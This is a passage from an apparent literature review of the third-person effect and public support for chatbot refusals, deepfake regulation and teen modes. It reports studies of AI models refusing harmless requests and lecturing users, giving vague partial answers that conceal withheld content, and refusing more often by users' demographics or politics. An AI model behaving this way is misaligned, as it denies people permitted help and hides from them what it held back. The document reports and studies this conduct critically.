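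The results for benefits complicate that reading. Americans who saw more benefit in AI wanted less regulation of its use in campaigns, but Taiwanese who saw more benefit wanted more regulation. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that people who expect great benefits and people who expect great risks both regard AI as powerful. If so, some of the demand for regulation may come not from disliking AI but from believing it is powerful, which is close to believing it can sway people.

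### What experiments have managed so far

Experiments can separate the two explanations in a way the regressions can't, because changing a belief at random leaves no other systematic difference between the groups. *Testing causal direction in the influence of presumed media influence* (2010) is the most direct attempt. In its first study, the researchers changed how influential participants thought pornography was, then measured their support for censorship. In the second, they changed how many people participants thought had seen a news story about a coming sugar shortage, then asked what participants intended to do. Both results supported the claim that presumed influence causes the response.

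This evidence supports the protective view more strongly than any number of correlations could. However, it concerns pornography, where the classic studies also found the link most readily. It also doesn't show whether participants wanted to protect the viewers or to protect themselves from what the viewers might do.

*Changing Americans’ Perception of the Prevalence of Misinformation Does Not Affect Support* (Spampatti, Globig and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants from a representative sample of 2,000 Americans were told that misinformation is rare. The information changed neither their worry about misinformation nor their support for content moderation. A follow-up with 1,377 Americans, *Worry about Misinformation and Its Spreaders, Not Their Perceived Prevalence* (Spampatti, Globig and colleagues, 2026), found that worry affected both people's estimates of how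 common misinformation was and their support for moderation. This fits the rival explanation, in which the feeling comes before the factual belief.

How common misinformation is and how easily it fools people are separate matters. Someone can accept that false stories are rare and still think her neighbours would fall for every one of them. Spampatti and colleagues corrected the belief about prevalence, so their result doesn't test the belief that other people are easily fooled, which is central to the third-person explanation.

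Grelle, Kuhn and colleagues (2024), in *The role of framing and effort in green nudging acceptance*, varied whom a policy seemed to be about. They used environmental "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding any, such as a canteen serving vegetarian dishes unless a diner asks for meat. Some participants read about what "visitors" would have to do, and others about what "you" would have to do. Earlier work had found more support for policies whose justification mentioned people in general, and Grelle and colleagues expected the same.

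In the larger of two experiments on nudges and laws, with 565 participants in Germany, people accepted nudges more readily when the wording addressed them personally, apparently because they thought the nudge would work better. For laws, the wording made no significant difference. A chatbot refusal resembles a law more than a nudge because it forbids something, so it isn't safe to assume that people will be stricter with others than with themselves.

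### An experiment that would decide it

The two methods address different parts of the problem, and a decisive experiment would combine them. It would first randomly assign people to answer a question about either their own access or someone else's. Half would read, "Suppose you ask a chatbot to write this. Should it refuse?" The other half would read the same question about another adult user. Both versions should give the user the same harmless purpose, such as preparing for a debate. Otherwise respondents may assume that they would mean well but a stranger would not, and their answers will reflect suspicion about motives.

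The experiment would also correct beliefs about others for a randomly chosen half of the participants. To do this without deceiving them, the researchers could first show several AI-written posts to a separate group, measure how much each post changed its readers' views, and keep the posts that changed very few readers' views. The chosen half would learn this result before answering. All participants would then rate the posts' influence on others and on themselves, because the test works only if the correction lowers the first rating and not the second.

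The other half, the comparison group, should read something about AI-written posts that makes no claim about how persuasive they are, because merely raising the subject may change attitudes. Northwestern University's *New research shows perceptions of online misinformation may undermine satisfaction with democracy* describes an experiment during the 2022 American midterm elections. Messages describing misinformation as highly influential and messages describing it as relatively rare both left people less satisfied with democracy than a control group.

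The explanations then lead to different results.

| Main reason for supporting refusals | Own request or another person's | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Others are easily swayed and need protection | More support for refusing others | Support falls when others ask and barely moves for one's own requests |
| I might be swayed myself | At least as much support for refusing me | Little change, unless the correction also lowers S |
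| AI should not produce such content at all | Similar support for both | Little change |
| Other people's mistakes would harm everyone | More support for refusing others | Support falls for election posts but not for advice that affects only the user |

The last row is why the experiment needs more than one kind of content. If a correction reduces support for refusing to write election posts, that support may have come from a wish to protect other voters or from fear of the election's result. Advice on extreme dieting mainly harms the person who follows it. If a matching correction about such advice also reduced support for refusing it to strangers, concern for them would be the better explanation. A request for weapons instructions would serve as a check, because the correction should not change support for refusing it.

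Such an experiment would have to be large. If the correction lowered the rating for others by half a point, the American coefficient of 0.31 would predict a drop in support of about 0.16 points. If answers varied as much as in the American survey, researchers would need roughly 1,500 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. To show that support falls by that much for other people's requests and not at all for one's own, they would need about 3,000 people in each of four groups for each kind of content. Asking the same people before and after the correction would reduce the number needed but could reveal the hypothesis to them.

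## What studies of ChatGPT, deepfakes and AI misinformation found

Since 2023, researchers have asked people how much deepfakes, ChatGPT and AI-written misinformation affect them and how much these affect others. They have usually compared the answers with support for government regulation, warning labels or education. None of the studies below asked whether a chatbot should refuse a request, so they provide only indirect evidence about attitudes toward refusals.

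### Whether AI produces the same self-other gap

In *Examining public perception and cognitive biases in the presumed influence of deepfakes*, Ahmed (2023) reported three early studies in which people in the United States and Singapore expected deepfakes to influence others more than themselves. They showed this third-person perception even though a convincing deepfake can fool careful viewers as easily as careless ones.

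Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025), in *Support for deepfake regulation*, also found that people thought deepfakes influenced others more than themselves. They surveyed 1,361 people aged 16 and over in Switzerland in September 2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 3.53 with "Deepfakes influence my own opinion" and 4.70 with a matching statement about the Swiss population. Only 57% had heard of deepfakes before the survey, so many respondents were estimating the national influence of something they had just learned about.

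In *The Third-Person Effect in Context of Generative AI’s Effects and Regulations*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) also found this gap in a survey of ChatGPT users, who thought the chatbot's negative effects were worse for other users and for society than for themselves.

Participants from three countries in *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance* acknowledged that AI-generated content could affect them, though they considered others more vulnerable. Fu and Li (2026) collected 726 questionnaires for *We Are Equally Vulnerable?* and found that people recognised how easily AI-generated misinformation influences them. The protective view best describes people who feel nearly immune to influence, and AI may leave fewer people feeling that way.

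The gap reverses for the benefits of AI. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,004 Americans for *I see a double-edged sword* and found that respondents tended to think they would gain more from ChatGPT's positive influence than other people would. The theory predicts this pattern, called first-person perception, for benefits.

### Deepfakes in Switzerland

The Swiss survey is the most detailed test of whether these beliefs correlate with support for restrictions. Vogler and colleagues averaged agreement with four statements: that deepfakes should be banned (5.28 out of 7), that the respondent supports legislation to ban them (5.22), that the government should regulate them (5.04), and that internet companies such as Google and Facebook should regulate them (4.85). They then estimated how each belief related to this average, controlling for the other beliefs, age, sex, education, language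 region and experience with deepfakes.

| Belief or attitude, rated from 1 to 7 | Change in support per extra point |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes influence the opinion of the Swiss population | 0.07 |
| Deepfakes influence my own opinion | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Deepfakes can create fake news and undermine trust in the media | 0.33 |
| Deepfakes threaten the Swiss economy | 0.26 |
| Deepfakes can manipulate elections and referendums | 0.00 (not significant) |
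| Deepfakes threaten my privacy, or someone may make one of me | 0.07 |
| I trust politics and the media | 0.09 |
| I can tell deepfakes from real content | 0.05 |

Support rose with presumed influence on others but not with presumed influence on oneself, as it must if the looser version of the protective view is right. The link was weak, however. Someone who answered 7 for the Swiss population would score only 0.35 points higher on support than an otherwise similar person who answered 2. Living in the French-speaking region raised support slightly more, by 0.38 points, even though French speakers saw less risk to politics and the media. Their support must have had some other source, perhaps different expectations of the state.

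The 0.07 estimate may understate the role of beliefs about others because the model also held perceived risk to the media constant. Suppose a man decides that deepfakes easily fool other people in his country, concludes that they endanger trust in the news, and therefore wants them banned. Holding perceived risk constant removes most of the effect of his belief on his support for a ban.

Vogler and colleagues' additional analyses make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Each extra point of presumed influence on others went with 0.31 more points of perceived risk to the media and 0.37 more points of perceived risk to the economy. Multiplying these by the coefficients for the two risks and adding the direct link gives

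0.07 + (0.31 × 0.33) + (0.37 × 0.26) ≈ 0.27

Risk to politics adds nothing because its coefficient is zero, and personal risk could add only a little. The result, 0.27, is close to the coefficient of 0.31 in the American survey on AI in election campaigns. It is the better figure if fears follow from beliefs about influence, but it is too high if people who already dislike deepfakes give high answers to every question about their dangers. It is unclear from the survey which is true, so the link is best read as somewhere between very weak and moderate.

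Neither coefficient would explain most of the support. If respondents had thought the Swiss population no more easily influenced than themselves, the average rating for others would have been 1.17 points lower. Average support would then have fallen from 5.10 to about 5.02 with the lower coefficient or about 4.78 with the higher one, both well above the midpoint of 4.

The result for elections is surprising, since a fake speech that sways voters is the usual example of a dangerous deepfake. Vogler and colleagues suggest that people may see this danger but doubt that the state can deal with it. Another possibility is that the questions overlapped. People who fear rigged referendums probably also fear fake news, and the effect of that shared worry may have been counted under the media questions.

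### Whether women showed a second-person effect

Vogler and colleagues expected a second-person effect, but the coefficient on the product of the two ratings was 0.02 and not significant. Women were overrepresented in the sample, so they weighted the answers to match the Swiss population by age and sex. Without the weights, the coefficient was 0.03 and barely significant. The two estimates are almost the same, so the difference in significance means little.

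This difference led the researchers to examine men and women separately, which they had not planned. The product's coefficient was 0.05 among women and about zero among men. Vogler and colleagues tentatively link this result to deepfake pornography, which mostly targets women. But they asked about influence on opinions, and their model already controlled for people's fear that someone would make a deepfake of them, so that fear can't easily explain the pattern.

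The coefficients also don't fit a simple second-person effect. Compared with a woman whose two ratings were average, predicted support was about 0.12 points higher among women whose ratings were both one standard deviation above average, and also among women whose ratings were both one standard deviation below. It was about 0.33 points lower among women who felt influenced themselves but saw little influence on others. The South Korean survey on COVID-19 misinformation had a similar pattern.

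### Why confident ChatGPT users want less regulation

Chung and colleagues found that their respondents tended to believe they could use ChatGPT more critically, ethically and efficiently than other people. The larger this perceived gap, the less they supported government regulation of ChatGPT and the more they supported programmes that teach people to use it well. This contradicts a simple version of the protective view, in which people who think they can handle ChatGPT and others can't should want the government to step in for the sake of those others.

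This is even more surprising because Chung and Wihbey had linked a similar pair of beliefs, about spotting misinformation, to third-person perception on social media.

One explanation is that confident users would lose something they value under regulation. For example, a lawyer might draft letters with ChatGPT and check every citation, but suspect that her colleagues don't. A rule that made the system more cautious would protect her colleagues' clients, but it would also take away help that she believes she uses safely. Most people would lose nothing they value if casino advertising were banned, so little competes with their wish to protect others. Even so, gamblers were less willing than non-gamblers to restrict the advertisements.

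People may also choose a remedy that fits the problem as they see it. Those who think others misuse ChatGPT because they lack skill may want to protect them, but prefer teaching to restrictions because they expect only teaching to solve the problem. Chung and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since both the gap in capability and the gap in expected benefit predicted support for literacy programmes.

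A third possibility is that beliefs about others have little to do with support for regulation. If confident people dislike regulation regardless of what they think of others, larger capability gaps will still go with less support, a weakness this measure shares with other gap scores. The gap depended on how much people thought they knew about ChatGPT, not how much they actually knew, which suggests that confidence itself plays a part.

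Perceived capability also differs from presumed influence, because someone can think that other people write poor prompts or cheat with ChatGPT without thinking that its answers influence them. The survey therefore doesn't refute the claim that presumed influence leads to support for restrictions, though it is evidence against the broader idea that people who have a low opinion of other users' abilities want those users restricted.

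Kim and colleagues found the opposite when they asked about ChatGPT's negative effects. They measured a social distance effect, the tendency to expect stronger effects on groups more remote from oneself, such as society as a whole. The size of this effect was related to ChatGPT users' support for regulating its use. The two surveys are compatible if people want restrictions when they believe others will be harmed, but not when they merely believe others are less skilled.

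Confidence may matter differently for deepfakes. In the Swiss survey, people who thought they could recognise deepfakes wanted slightly more regulation, although Vogler and colleagues had predicted they would want less. People mostly encounter deepfakes made by others, so someone who can spot them loses little if they disappear. ChatGPT is a tool that people use for their own purposes, and refusals restrict that use. Confident users may therefore oppose refusals for the same reasons they oppose regulation of ChatGPT, even when the refused output would resemble a deepfake.

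### Three generations in Taiwan

Tseng, Li and Wu (2025), in *Exploring the Antecedents of Risk Perception toward Generative AI*, used the 2024 Taiwan Internet Survey to examine Generation X, Millennials and Generation Z separately. The sample size is 974 in the article's English summary and 979 in its Chinese summary. All three generations thought that the risks of AI technology affected others more than themselves. This perception did not significantly predict attitudes to legal regulation of AI in any of the three generations.

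Dividing the sample made a weak link harder to detect. If the three groups were equal in size and the true correlation in each was .12, which is typical of older media, each test would have had roughly a 58% chance of detecting it, and all three would have missed it only about 7% of the time. The result is moderate evidence that the usual link is absent or weaker here.

The survey is weaker evidence about presumed influence in particular, because it asked about the risks of AI. Someone who worries that AI will take other people's jobs would show third-person perception on this measure even if they didn't believe that AI output persuades anyone.

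Familiarity with AI predicted attitudes to regulation somewhat better, though not consistently. Millennials and Generation X members who used ChatGPT more were less favourable to legal regulation, as were Generation Z members with higher AI literacy. These findings resemble the American result for confident users but differ from Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey of Germans and Americans, in which more frequent AI users rated safety measures as more important in a service they choose for themselves. Frequent users may want safety measures in the products they use without wanting legal regulation.

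Experience with AI did not reliably explain the self-other gap. ChatGPT use did not predict the gap in any generation, and higher AI literacy was associated with a smaller gap only in Generation X.

### An experiment with false health messages

Chen and Chiu (2026), in *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, found a *larger* third-person gap among people with higher AI literacy. They recruited Taiwanese users of the messaging app LINE through university courses, social media advertisements and community organisations.

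In the first of two stages, 497 participants read false health messages. GPT-4 had written some of them, with invented evidence such as a "Harvard Medical School 2024 report", and the researchers had adapted the others from false messages in circulation. Participants could tell which were which 53.2% of the time, barely better than chance. They also answered four questions about a message's influence on themselves and four about its influence on the general public.

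Participants saw a larger gap between the effect on others and the effect on themselves if they rated their own AI literacy higher (standardised coefficient .22), described themselves as critical thinkers (.18) or felt confident about checking information (.24). Those who found it mentally demanding to judge a message saw a smaller gap (−.30). Chen and Chiu call this demand cognitive load and suggest that people who struggle to judge a message realise that they are vulnerable too. If so, third-person perception could shrink among knowledgeable people as AI output becomes more convincing.

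Chen and Chiu write that literacy "amplified" the gap and cognitive load "weakened" it, but they did not experimentally vary either one. People who think well of themselves may report high literacy, little mental effort and little influence, which would produce the same coefficients.

The second stage gives reason to doubt that literacy widens the gap and that cognitive load narrows it. Chen and Chiu randomly assigned 378 participants to read about travel or to take one of three short courses, on how AI produces false information, on fact-checking, or on recognising emotional manipulation. All three courses narrowed the gap, by 0.38 to 0.52 points, though the course on AI should have widened it if literacy has that effect. The course on manipulation also reduced cognitive load from 5.18 to 3.91, which should have widened the gap if load narrows it. Perhaps participants learned that they had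 been vulnerable themselves, or that other people could learn the same skills in 15 minutes.

In the first stage, participants with a larger gap were more supportive of mandatory labels on AI content and of media literacy education. They were also less willing to forward a message unchanged and more willing to forward it with a warning. Chen and Chiu cite a coefficient of .34 in connection with labelling, which would be high for research on the third-person effect. However, someone can support labels and still oppose AI refusals.

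The courses changed which remedies people preferred. Support for literacy education rose by 0.24 to 0.42 points more than support for labels, which is unsurprising because the courses had improved participants' own judgement. Before the training, participants with a larger gap had supported education while doubting that it would work on others. The course on how AI works also raised trust in platforms to regulate themselves by 0.38 points, compared with a fall of 0.02 among those who read about travel. Chen and Chiu suggest that participants who learned how difficult detection is saw less point in government mandates.

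### Restriction or correction

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The (Un)desirable shield*, surveyed 2,373 Americans about warning labels on AI-generated disinformation concerning both parties' candidates in the 2024 presidential election. People who thought the labels had a stronger effect on the public supported restrictive policies more. Thinking the labels had a stronger effect on themselves was not linked to greater support for those policies, but these people were more inclined to take steps of their own, such as improving their AI literacy.

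This resembles the protective pattern, since beliefs about others go with support for rules for everyone and beliefs about oneself go with self-help, but the question was about the influence of the labels, not of the disinformation. Someone who thinks that labels work on other people has less reason to want anything stronger. The respondents who wanted restrictions anyway may have had confidence in interventions generally, or may have thought the public was easily swayed by warnings as well as lies.

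Fu and Li asked people about AI-generated misinformation. Those who thought it had more influence on others were more willing to take corrective actions, which counter false content, as were those who thought it had more influence on themselves. Neither belief was significantly related to restrictive actions, which limit such content.

Seen together, the studies suggest that the remedy matters at least as much as the content:

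| Study | Content | Outcome | Pattern found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogler and colleagues | Deepfakes | Bans, government regulation and company regulation, combined | Influence on others: weak positive link; influence on oneself: none |
| Kim and colleagues | ChatGPT's negative effects | Regulation of its use | Social distance effect related to support |
| Chung and colleagues | ChatGPT | Government regulation | Larger gap in capability, less support |
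| Chung and colleagues | ChatGPT | Literacy programmes | Larger gaps in capability and benefit, more support |
| Tseng and colleagues | Risks of AI | Government regulation | No link with the self-other gap in any generation |
| Chen and Chiu | False health messages | Mandatory labels and literacy education | Larger self-other gap, more support for both |
| Wei and colleagues | Labels on political disinformation | Restrictive policies | Influence on others: positive link; influence on oneself: none |
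| Fu and Li | AI misinformation | Restrictive actions | No link with influence on others or oneself |
| Fu and Li | AI misinformation | Corrective actions | Positive links with both |

In every study that measured support for education, labels or correction, support was higher among people who saw more influence on others, or a larger gap between the influence on others and on themselves. For bans and regulation, the relationship ranged from positive to negative. Concern for others may therefore be common among people who use or encounter AI, but it may not reliably lead them to want restrictions. If that holds for chatbots, many people who worry about other users might be satisfied with an answer that includes a warning, and might see a refusal as going too far.

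These studies provide the least evidence about limits set by companies, the outcome closest to a refusal. Only Vogler and colleagues included a question about company rules in their measure of support, and they combined it with three questions about bans and government. The question also named Google and Facebook, so respondents may have pictured a platform removing a video rather than a developer's system declining to make one. Trust in politics and the media predicted support in their survey. For refusals, trust in the developer might matter more, since the developer both writes the rule and applies it.

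The choice of content may also make the link look weaker than it is for refusals in general. Much of the content in these studies is political misinformation, and research on older media found the link least reliable for news and politics. That research found the link most readily for pornography, but none of the studies in the table examined sexual output separately or covered AI companions, chatbots used for friendship or romance. The Swiss respondents may have had sexual deepfakes in mind, but the two questions about presumed influence covered only influence on opinions.

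## What people want when the refusal falls on them

Someone who supports refusals to protect other users has no obvious reason to want her own requests refused. When she asks a chatbot for a cruel joke or an argument for an unpopular policy, she presumably trusts herself to handle the answer. The protective view predicts that people will dislike refusals of their own requests and prefer limits they can lift for themselves.

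People dislike refusals, but we can learn little from that, because nearly everyone who asks for something would rather get it. Stronger evidence would come from people who think a chatbot should grant their request but refuse the same request from strangers. The experiment proposed earlier would look for that difference, but existing studies of refusals cover only the reactions of the person who asked.

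### How users vote on refusals

On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a request, compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with only one request.

Pasch separated ethical reasons for holding back, such as safety or legality, from technical ones, such as lacking access to live data. He also separated refusals, which withhold the answer, from disclaimers, which state a concern but attempt the task anyway. After labelling 3,500 answers by hand, he trained a small language model to label the rest, and it matched his labels on 88% of a test set. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of all answers.

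Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, and most of the rest were losses or ties. Refusals did much worse, especially when the other model gave an ordinary answer.

| Type of answer | Won, all comparisons | Won, against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, with the competing models and the length and relevance of their answers held constant. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgement of the user, whereas a technical one looks like a limit of the product. Technical refusals may also compete against worse answers, since if neither model can look up today's gold price, for example, the one that answers is probably guessing.

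The penalty was smaller for requests that an automated OpenAI filter flagged as potentially harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons for flagged requests and 7% for the others. They did best on requests flagged for hate (17%) and illegal activity (15%), although there were only 41 hate requests. Some of these voters may have been testing whether a model would refuse, and hoping that it would. Refusals won only 5% of comparisons for sexual requests and 5% for violent ones. Pasch gives identical win, loss and tie rates for those two categories even though they differ greatly in size, so one row may be a copying error.

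Most ethical refusals (70%) responded to requests that the filter did not flag, such as light-hearted jokes or questions about cheating in a video game. Wording also made a difference. A refusal was 9 percentage points more likely to win if it was one standard deviation longer than average, and 1.6 points more likely if it stuck more closely to the subject of the request.

These votes fit the prediction that people dislike refusals of their own requests, but they come from a self-selected group. Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose to compare models, and they vote only on answers to their own requests. People who think a chatbot should never write a racist joke rarely ask for one, so they cast few of the votes on whether it should refuse. The votes would support the protective view only if the people who rejected refusals want an exception for themselves, but they may instead want fewer refusals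 for everyone.

### Whether style or motive matters more

An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning requests to people. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans each rate a chatbot's answers to eight requests. The researchers gave each request a motive, harmless in half the cases and harmful in the rest. For example, a participant who asked how to start a fire without matches might play a camper or a criminal planning to destroy evidence.

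For half the participants, the chatbot fully answered the harmless requests and held back on the harmful ones. For the other half, it did the reverse. It held back in four ways: declining outright (direct refusal), declining with a reason (explained refusal), declining but offering related information (redirection), or giving a vague, general answer without admitting that it had left anything out (partial compliance). The averages below are on scales from 1 to 7.

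| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.96 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 5.34 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 4.51 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 4.25 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 3.60 |

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance because it lowered satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. But participants also rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal with a stated reason, even though it conceals that the chatbot is withholding something. Some of its appeal probably comes from people not noticing what they didn't get. Partial compliance resembles the soft moderation that Greene and Shapiro found, and a developer that relied on it would please users partly by hiding its content policy from them.

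The researchers conclude that the user's motive hardly mattered. It explained 0.04% of the variation in judgements of ethical appropriateness, compared with 21.9% for the style of response. They add that people with harmful motives reacted *more* negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones. Their own coefficients imply the opposite for direct refusals. Their model subtracts 0.80 points of satisfaction whenever the chatbot's response doesn't suit the motive, and in this design every refusal of a harmless request was such a mismatch. Compared with a full answer to a harmless request, satisfaction with a direct refusal was therefore

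harmless motive: −3.14 − 0.80 = −3.94

harmful motive: −3.14 + 0.47 − 0.61 = −3.28

People seem to resent a refusal most when they know they meant no harm. When participants were playing someone with a harmful purpose, they minded a direct refusal about 0.7 points less, but they were also about 0.3 points less satisfied with a full answer. These differences nearly cancel when the ratings are averaged, which makes motive look less important than it was.

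Even participants in the harmful role were far more satisfied with a full answer than with a direct refusal, and rated it more ethically appropriate. One reason may be that the questions looked innocent. Refusing to explain how vaccines work is strange, whatever the person asking plans to do with the answer. Zheng and colleagues also couldn't confirm that participants stayed in role. Their results are more informative about needless refusals of ordinary questions than about refusals of plainly dangerous requests.

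### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. Pasch's votes concern models from 2024 or earlier, and Zheng and colleagues used answers written by GPT-4o. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They showed 599 people a series of 18 answers, some correct and some false. For most participants, the series also included refusals, which expressed a lack of knowledge and were unrelated to content policy.

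Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Participants also did not think a system that sometimes refused was more accurate when it did answer.

Nahar and colleagues' participants disliked refusals that involved no judgement about anyone and could have spared them a false answer. This weakens an explanation of the Chatbot Arena votes that a supporter of the protective view might offer, which is that people reject refusals because they believe the rules exist for more gullible users. Frustration at not getting an answer may explain much of the dislike in the earlier studies too.

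Newer models are also unlikely to have avoided the problem by refusing more tactfully. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the models justified their refusals mainly on ethical grounds, often calling the request itself wrong, although they frequently offered a safer alternative. No users rated these refusals, and Pasch's voters were somewhat more tolerant when a request was clearly harmful. Still, the ethical refusals those voters liked least remained common in 2026.

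### Double standards about using AI

Research on AI use comes closer to comparing what people accept for themselves with what they accept for others. *Acceptability lies in the eye of the beholder* (Celiktutan, Klesse and Tuk, 2024) reports nine studies with 4,498 participants, who considered their own use of ChatGPT more acceptable than other people's. They thought they mostly used it for inspiration, while others used it to avoid doing the work. According to Workplace Insight's *People think GenAI is perfectly fine in their own work*, participants credited themselves with 54% of the work they produced with ChatGPT and other people with 38% of theirs.

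A student with this double standard might approve when a chatbot refuses to complete other people's assignments, as Gemini did in the case El Touny described, but be annoyed when it refuses to complete hers. The protective view predicts the same pattern, but her reason would be that she suspects other students' purposes, not that she believes ChatGPT's answers sway them.

People can also hold themselves to a stricter standard than they hold others. Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, asked 765 Americans about tools that use AI to alter a person's messages, voice or appearance on video. Some participants judged their own use and others judged other people's. On a scale from 0 to 100, average acceptability was 52.9 for participants' own use and 57.6 for other people's, a small difference.

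Participants may have been stricter with themselves because they didn't much want to use these tools. They rated their own likelihood of using them at 40 out of 100 and other people's at 71. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, notes that the data are from 2021 and 2022, before many of today's tools were widely used. By contrast, Celiktutan and colleagues asked about tasks such as job applications and student assignments, where help from ChatGPT is obviously appealing. People may be most lenient with themselves about the uses that tempt them.

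Purcell and colleagues' participants still trusted others less than themselves. Each extra point of acceptability was associated with 0.78 more points of expected use when participants considered themselves, but only 0.34 more when they considered others. They evidently expected other people to use these tools even when doing so was unacceptable.

Neither team asked about refusals. Chung and colleagues' survey also showed that people can have a low opinion of other users without wanting them restricted.

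### Rules for everyone or personal settings

Someone who supports refusals may prefer a rule for everybody, and put up with being refused herself, because a personal setting does nothing to protect other users. This complicates the prediction about limits that people can lift for themselves.

Jhaver and Zhang (2023), in *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?*, tested this preference in social media moderation. In November 2022, they asked 984 American adults whether platforms should remove hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content for all users, and whether platforms should offer a setting that lets each user decide how much of it to filter out. Depending on the type of content, 66% to 73% supported removal and 70% to 73% supported the setting, so many people wanted both.

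The researchers then made respondents choose one.

| | Hate speech | Violent content | Sexually explicit content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the personal setting | 52.4% | 52.0% | 55.3% |
| Change in odds of choosing it, per extra point of presumed influence on others | × 0.74 | × 0.75 | × 0.86 |
| Change in odds of choosing it, high rather than low support for free speech | × 2.70 | × 2.24 | × 1.97 |

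A multiplier below 1 means that people were less likely to choose the personal setting. Suppose someone rates the influence of hate speech on others at 4 out of 7 and has a 50% chance of choosing the setting. An otherwise similar person who rates it at 7 would have about a 28% chance. For sexually explicit content, the chance would be about 39%. If the two people differed only in that the second had high support for free speech, the second person's chance would be 73% for hate speech and 66% for sexually explicit content.

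This is some of the best evidence for the protective view, because a respondent who chose a rule for everybody gave up control over her own feed. It also shows that values and beliefs about influence can both affect one decision. People who presumed more influence on others were also more likely to support the personal setting when the researchers asked about it separately. They seem to have wanted more protection of every kind, and to have chosen the stronger one when they had to pick.

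Like Jhaver's models of support for bans, these models leave out presumed influence on oneself and may overstate concern for others. Because the setting included an option for no filtering, the slim majorities who supported the setting include people who want no restrictions as well as people who want to choose their own.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to chatbots. A personal setting on social media hides posts that users never asked for, whereas one on a chatbot would mainly serve people who want to lift a limit, and they could then publish what they get. Someone who wants to protect others therefore has more reason to oppose a setting that unlocks fake videos of politicians than one that unlocks a violent story for private reading.

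### What AI developers can offer

A developer can apply one rule to everybody, let users change some limits, or vary the limits according to what it infers about each user. Whether people would like one of these approaches is a separate question from whether it makes the developer's content policy legitimate.

One rule for everybody suits people who fear that other adults are easily swayed and people who object to AI producing certain content at all. It burdens users with harmless purposes, who resented direct refusals most in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

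An adult mode is a compromise between a fixed rule and a personal setting, because it lifts certain limits only for users who show that they are 18 or older. Half of the worried comments in Jhaver's earlier survey suggest that many people want refusals mainly to protect children, and an adult mode should appeal to them. It would not address worries about gullible adults. It would help adults who distrust their own self-control only if the developer let them lock their own settings.

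OpenAI automatically places ChatGPT users in a teen version if they say they are between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026). *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version avoids romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. It also limits violent and sexual role play and content that promotes unhealthy eating.

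Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI went further in November and will no longer give teenagers practical details about weapons, even when nothing suggests a violent purpose.

Public opinion may not be the main reason for these changes. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) notes that OpenAI was facing several lawsuits over young people who had died or been harmed.

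ChatGPT's age-detection system can mistake adults for teenagers. According to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), the system considers the topics a user often discusses, the time of day they use ChatGPT, how and how often they use it, and the age of the account. It can classify someone as a teenager even if the date of birth on the account is an adult's. An adult can reverse the decision by submitting a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

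Even a fairly accurate system could misclassify many adults. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of users are under 18, and that the system detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. Out of every 1,000 users, it would place 90 teenagers and 45 adults in the teen version, so a third of the users there would be adults. Those adults would get refusals designed for teenagers and could avoid them only by giving up some privacy.

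An age-based limit is close to what people want, according to the protective view, because it restricts users most people consider vulnerable and leaves most adults alone. But it may miss many of the people the public worries about. In the gambling study by Youn and colleagues, respondents thought casino and lottery advertisements had more influence on other adults than on children.

Developers could apply extra limits to vulnerable adults by looking for signs of distress or dependence in their conversations. Because of self-enhancement, few people think of themselves as easily influenced, so many would probably support these limits in general but resent a chatbot classifying them as vulnerable.

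Models can also vary their refusals without anyone intending it. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model that OpenAI has since replaced, a short biography of an imaginary user before each request. The model refused requests for restricted or illegal information more often when the user was young, female or Asian American. Some of these differences may come from the particular biographies, because ChatGPT wrote them, and two sets for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates for such information.

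The model refused political requests more often when they conflicted with the user's apparent views. It refused 76% of requests for conservative positions when the imaginary user was liberal, but 44% when the user was conservative. For liberal positions, it refused 68% of requests from conservative users and 40% from liberal ones. These rates overstate how often the model refused in general, because the researchers kept only requests that it refused for some users and not for others. But if the model treated real users the same way, someone who asked only for arguments on her own side would have underestimated how often it refused the same requests from other people.

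## Whether other people are more easily influenced

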